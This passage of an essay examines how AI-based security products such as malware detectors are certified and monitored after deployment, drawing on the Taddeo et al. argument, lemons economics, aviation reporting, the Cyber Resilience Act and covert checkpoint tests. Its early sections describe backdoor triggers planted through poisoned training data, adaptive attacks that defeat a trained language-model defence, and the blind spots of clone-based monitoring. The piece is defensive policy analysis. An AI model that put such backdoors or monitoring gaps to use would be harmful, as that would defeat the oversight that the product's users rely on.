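A product certificate could report a test with a panel of analysts, stating their experience, how long they had used the tool and how many alerts they handled per hour. The most useful figure would be how often they missed attacks that the tool had cleared, compared with how often similar analysts missed those attacks without the tool. A vendor could improve this figure by hiring unusually good analysts, so the laboratory should choose the panel. Each customer could then test its own staff with planted cases. Until then, it should assume that its analysts will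 miss any attack the tool misses.

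## Monitoring in service and the case against trusting certificates

A company that installs a certified malware detector still has to decide how closely to monitor it. Some researchers argue that nobody should trust such a product, however good its certificate, and that standards should aim at something other than trust.

### An argument against trust

The best-known version comes from Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*. It runs as follows:

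1. To trust someone with a task is to delegate it with little or no control over how they carry it out.
2. Delegating in this way makes sense only if one can judge how likely the other party is to behave as expected, and how much harm would follow if they didn't.
3. The past behaviour of an AI security product doesn't support such a judgement. It neither predicts resistance to future attacks nor rules out a hidden attack that has already succeeded.
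4. Trust in these products is therefore unwarranted, and standards that try to win users' trust are risky. Standards should instead support reliance, which means delegating the task but keeping some control over it, including the ability to stop it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about past behaviour. Taddeo and colleagues support it with an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network on falsely labelled pictures of stop signs with a special sticker. The network then classified any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign but classified other signs normally. A malware detector with a similar backdoor could have a perfect record for a year, until the attacker used the trigger. Testers can't check for every possible trigger because there are too many inputs to try.

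The claim is too strong, though. If three specialists needed six days to get a program past a detector, a buyer has learned something about how other attackers with the same skills and tools would fare, at least for a while. The claim also depends heavily on how the paper defines trust. By that definition nobody trusts an airliner, since airlines inspect their aircraft constantly, but most people would say that one can trust a thing and still check it. Few policymakers want trust without monitoring. The OECD's principles on AI, which the paper cites with approval, call for continuous monitoring. The practical advice still holds because it needs only the weaker claim that a good record is not enough.

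### Three requirements for controlled reliance

Taddeo and colleagues want standards to impose three requirements in full on AI that protects critical infrastructure or national security. They accept that, because of the cost, ordinary commercial products may meet them only in part.

The first is in-house development, under which suppliers should design and train their own models, and collect and check their own data, because an intruder who breaks into a cloud service could reach both. Many current products could not comply. Several detectors in AV-Comparatives' tests run on Bitdefender's engine, and a response agent may depend on a language model that few companies could afford to train. A malware detector also needs examples of malware, which criminals write and outsiders often supply, so its vendor can't produce all the data itself. Requiring records of where each model and file came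 from, as the European standard EN 304 223 already does, is more realistic.

The second is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the attacks that succeed. Taddeo and colleagues say its value depends on how refined the attacks are, so they want standards to set a minimum. Experience since 2019 suggests this would be difficult. MetaSecAlign, one of the language-model defences retested in 2025, was trained on attacks, and adaptive attackers still beat it 96% of the time. A certifier would learn more by measuring how much effort an attack takes than by confirming that the training took place.

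The third requirement is constant monitoring against a clone. The supplier keeps an identical copy of the system in controlled conditions, attacks it regularly to establish how it normally behaves, and compares the deployed system with the copy. A difference between the two raises an alarm. Taddeo and colleagues think that the supplier could set the tolerance for differences at zero if the system also meets the other two requirements.

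Suppose that the vendor of the invented detector, version 7.2, sends every file to both the customer's copy and a clone.

| What happens | Customer's copy | Clone | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the model on the customer's server | Wrong verdict | Right verdict | Yes |
| An attacker disguises a file until it passes | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict | No |
| The vendor unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict | No |
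| Criminals switch to a kind of malware the model can't recognise | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict | No |

The clone reveals only changes made after the vendor copied the model. If the model stays fixed between updates, the vendor can detect those changes far more easily by checking the file's digital signature. A clone is more useful for a product that keeps learning at the customer's site, such as an intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. An intruder could slowly train the detector to accept an attack, and a clone that never received the intruder's traffic would still flag it. But the two copies would also diverge for harmless reasons, so a tolerance of zero would produce constant alarms.

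Language models raise a similar difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. If two runs of the same response agent agree on 98% of alerts, comparing them on 10,000 alerts a day would produce 200 disagreements a day even without an attack.

Comparing the product with a rival's detector instead of a clone would expose some disguised files. Monitoring for drift and regularly updating the assurance case cover other gaps. None of these methods reveals an attack that every tool misses, so someone also has to learn from break-ins.

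### What buyers read into a certificate

Buyers may supervise a product less than they should because they misunderstand its certificate. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Masaryk University researcher Mariia Bakhtina says that most people take "certified" to mean that someone has checked a product against all the criteria that matter for its type and found that it meets them, but that a Common Criteria evaluation covers only the claims the vendor wrote down.

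A FIPS 140 validation is even easier to misread. FIPS 140 is an American standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. A vendor could truthfully advertise a validation because its detector encrypts messages with an approved module, even though the validation doesn't cover the rest of the detector.

Bakhtina recommends that a purchasing manager start by checking the exact version, the assurance level, the threats considered, the evaluated configuration and whatever the vendor declared out of scope. Finding these in a document of up to about 100 pages could take more than an hour for someone who doesn't know the scheme. For version 7.2, the manager would find that the certificate doesn't cover the central server. The manager can't learn from the document whether the certificate is still active, what researchers have found since, or how the product compares with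 others on the shortlist.

She also cites her team's finding, from Janovsky and colleagues, that most known vulnerabilities in certified products became public after certification. This supports her warning that certificates become outdated, but it doesn't measure how well evaluators work, because the longer a product is on sale, the more time people have to find its flaws. She bases her account of what buyers believe on experience and cites no survey.

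### When the vendor pays the examiner

Certificates exist because sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, but buyers can't tell which is which. If they offer the average of $1,500, the owners of reliable cars won't sell. Soon nearly all the cars on the market are lemons and the price falls towards $1,000. A believable certificate would let owners prove that their cars are reliable and get a fair price.

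A certificate is believable only if the examiner has a reason to be strict, and a laboratory that vendors choose and pay may lose business if it fails many products. Under Common Criteria, national authorities license the laboratories to keep them strict. But writing around 2009, Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many vulnerabilities people later found in the products it had evaluated.

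Vendors can influence the test as well as the tester. American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a set time but left out "bumping", in which a burglar inserts a specially cut key and taps it with a hammer. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written these standards and chosen threats they could deal with fairly easily. A detection test that uses only malware from existing collections also leaves out a real threat if attackers rewrite their files.

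British banks described the terminals on which shoppers type their card PINs as "Common Criteria Evaluated". The terminals were required to make tampering cost an attacker at least $25,000, but researchers found it trivial to tamper with the two most common models. A laboratory had evaluated the terminals, but GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the scheme, denied responsibility because nobody had submitted them for certification. The banks' trade association kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential.

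Anderson and Fuloria add that banks used such security claims to blame customers for fraud, which gave the banks less reason to prevent it. They expected better results in industrial control systems, where a plant's owner is often large enough to make demands and bears the loss if a saboteur gets in. Shell, for instance, had agreed to push for one certifier's approval when purchasing. Customers of AI security products also bear most of the loss from a break-in, but few are as powerful as Shell. A group of customers, or their insurers, could jointly choose and pay the laboratory.

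### When the worse sellers buy the seal

A lax certificate can be worse than useless. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed privacy seals from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine. To find out which sites deserved trust, it used data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems checked for junk mail and spyware by signing up for emails and installing downloads.

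| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy, among certified sites | Untrustworthy, among sites without that seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so seeing its seal should have made a visitor more suspicious. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection: disreputable sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Across its whole membership, not only the popular sites, the share of bad sites rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006.

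BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and did better, although with only three bad sites the difference could be due to chance. Because of its strictness, however, it built up a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements are consistent with Edelman's figures, because TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and set no limits on spyware or the volume of email. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Because complex sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, he repeated the analysis on those sites alone, and TRUSTe's members still did worse.

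Common Criteria certification involves months of laboratory work, unlike the website seals of the 2000s, but the same economic condition applies. A certificate separates good products from bad ones only if it costs less for the vendor of a good product to obtain than for the vendor of a bad one. Signed updates and encrypted connections cost about the same whether the detector catches 99% of malware or 60%, so the vendor of a weak detector can get a certificate for those features just as easily. If the certificate required a detector to withstand 20 days of attack by specialists, the vendor of a weak detector would have to spend much more to pass.

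### The case for certificates

Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, defended the scheme by adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, calling it the worst way to evaluate security products except for all the others that people have tried. A buyer who stops relying on certificates because they are imperfect still has to choose a product, and may end up relying on advertisements.

Certificates set a minimum standard that removes the worst products, even when it is below what the buyer needs. Common Criteria lets a product pass with a weakness only if exploiting it takes more effort than the chosen level covers. The Philippine Star's *Security you get what you pay for* (2002) overstates this rule when it says that vendors have to fix the vulnerabilities that evaluators find before they can complete the evaluation.

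Certification also forces vendors to disclose information that buyers would otherwise never learn and that can help long after the purchase. In 2017 researchers found that chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Estonia's identity cards used these chips, but according to Janovsky and colleagues the government heard about the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with the cards. An Austrian organisation had sent a memo to every EU country in June, but it named only two products from another vendor. When Janovsky and colleagues later searched the public certification documents, their software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to those. The software missed the Estonian card, which was linked to the flaw only when someone with expert knowledge noticed that it shared a code library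 with the others.

Certificates let buyers compare products against the same requirements, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because failed attempts are not published. Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, notes that vendors can keep returning to the laboratory until they pass, and only the final report becomes public. One product may therefore have passed on its first attempt and another with an identical certificate on its fifth. Shostack concedes that he would want a private trial run if he were the vendor.

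### What aviation does after approval

A certificate can be a reasonable starting point if someone keeps checking the product after it is certified. In aviation, the law requires this. Under EU rules, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers must report listed safety problems, including near misses, within 72 hours, and their employer then has 72 hours to inform the authority. Employers may not punish people for honest mistakes, because staff who fear punishment hide their mistakes. In the United States, a confidential system run by NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt.

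After a serious accident, a state body investigates. It is independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the authority that approved the aircraft, and its job is to prevent similar accidents, not to assign blame. If the aircraft is unsafe, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or stop flying it.

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flying from Mexico to the United States suddenly pitched down, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November EASA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to fix the computers before the aircraft next carried passengers. The directive affected about 6,000 aircraft, most of which could be fixed in a few hours by reinstalling the previous software version. Airlines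 had fixed nearly all of them within days.

The system can also fail. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered Boeing's customers to add instructions to the flight manual. It let the aircraft keep flying even though its own analysts estimated that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a permanent fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

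Computer security has only partial equivalents. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major attacks, but it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025, during an investigation. Some agencies can issue binding orders. In January 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies about two days to disconnect certain Ivanti remote-access gateways that attackers were exploiting, but the order did not apply to private companies. Such an order is also harder to write for a malware detector, since customers can't safely switch it off.

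### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the EU's closest equivalent to occurrence reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single online platform. The duty also covers products that were already on the market.

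| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround | Within a month of the full notification |

The report goes to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The recipients do not include the laboratory and certification body that approved the product, though EUCC has its own rules on telling the certification body about vulnerabilities.

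It is unclear whether vendors must report a missed attack. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission. If a disguised file that gets past a detector "exploits a vulnerability", a vendor might have to report several such files a day. Otherwise, the vendor never has to report its product's most important failures.

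The definition of a severe incident is no clearer on this point. It includes events that can lead to malicious code running on the user's network, which is what happens when a detector misses malware. But the event must also affect the security of the product, and a detector that misjudges a file is otherwise intact. Mondaq's example is an attacker who takes over the vendor's channel for security updates, which resembles a break-in more than an evasion. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's in 2024 would probably count, since manufacturers must indicate whether they suspect a malicious cause, which implies that accidents are reportable too.

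The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports of near misses, but Help Net Security says it will in a later phase. For a detector, a near miss might be an attack that the product missed but a firewall or an alert employee stopped. Near misses provide lessons with little harm, and aviation gets most of its reports from them.

### Suspension and withdrawal

A certification body that learns of a serious problem can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Under EUCC, it can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the vendor works on the problem, and the national authority can allow longer. Suspension or withdrawal puts pressure on a vendor whose customers require certified products, but unlike an airworthiness directive, it doesn't oblige existing customers to do anything.

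Known vulnerabilities don't seem to be a common reason for ending a certificate early. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 Common Criteria certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests that someone ended them early. Only two of those products had a publicly known vulnerability. The official portal doesn't list reasons, so a buyer can't tell whether a certificate ended because of a dangerous flaw, an administrative mistake or a vendor's decision to sell something else. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the reason, which would take little effort.

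### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

Waiting for reports of failures works badly when nobody notices the failures. Airport authorities therefore send undercover testers through checkpoints with hidden weapons or fake bombs. In June 2015 ABC News reported the results of such tests by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. The testers got through in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of 96%. Allowing for chance, the true miss rate for such attacks was very probably above 88%.

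The checkpoints used approved equipment. In one test an alarm went off, but the officer who then searched the tester failed to find a fake bomb taped to his back. The alarm would have counted as a success in a laboratory test of the scanner. The covert test measured the scanner, the officer and the procedures together, against testers who chose their own methods.

These testers may have been better than most real attackers because they knew the procedures from the inside, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% of ordinary weapons got through. The department still responded by reassigning the TSA's acting head and ordering new training for officers and new tests of the equipment. In 2017 ABC News reported a miss rate of around 80% in another round of tests.

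Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has similarly required the most important financial firms, including large banks, to undergo a realistic attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Only a few employees know about it in advance. The tests show whether the firm's detectors and analysts catch an intruder who is trying to avoid them. The financial supervisor receives a summary, but nobody has to share the results with the bodies that certify the detectors.

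### Evidence that stays with the vendor

Vendors know much more about their products' failures than any certifier does. Many detectors send records of activity on customers' machines to the vendor, which stores them for weeks or months. When the vendor learns of new malware, it can search those records for earlier appearances. If it finds that the file ran on 400 machines and that the detector flagged it on only 60 at the time, it has measured 340 misses and can see how long each lasted.

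No certificate described so far requires the vendor to report these counts. The counts would leave out attacks that nobody discovers, so they would give only a minimum number of misses, but a certifier could compare them from one quarter to the next and ask the vendor to explain any increase. Vendors may also hold the results of their own attack exercises, private reports from researchers who found a way past the product, and the findings of specialists who cleaned up after break-ins.

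Even the evidence that certification bodies see is often not public. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 updates to certified products that had developed known vulnerabilities. According to several of the updates, the flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but the explanation is in the impact analysis report, which is confidential. Three flaws in one product were public before it was certified and were fixed three years after certification.

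Secrecy is sometimes justified. A vendor that published how a disguised file got past its detector would give criminals the method, and retraining the model may take weeks. According to the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries on security grounds in exceptional circumstances, under detailed rules that the Commission adopted in December 2025. The reporting platform will also attract spies and criminals, since it collects information about flaws that vendors may not have fixed yet.

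Most of the danger comes from publishing the details of an attack. A terrorist who read in 2015 that checkpoints had missed 67 of 70 fake weapons and bombs learned that the checkpoints were weak, but not how to repeat the tests. Similarly, a vendor could publish the number of attacks its detector missed in the previous quarter, and how long it took to find them, without describing any of them. Regulators would need to check the figures and require them from every vendor at once, because the only company to publish its misses would look worse than competitors that kept quiet.
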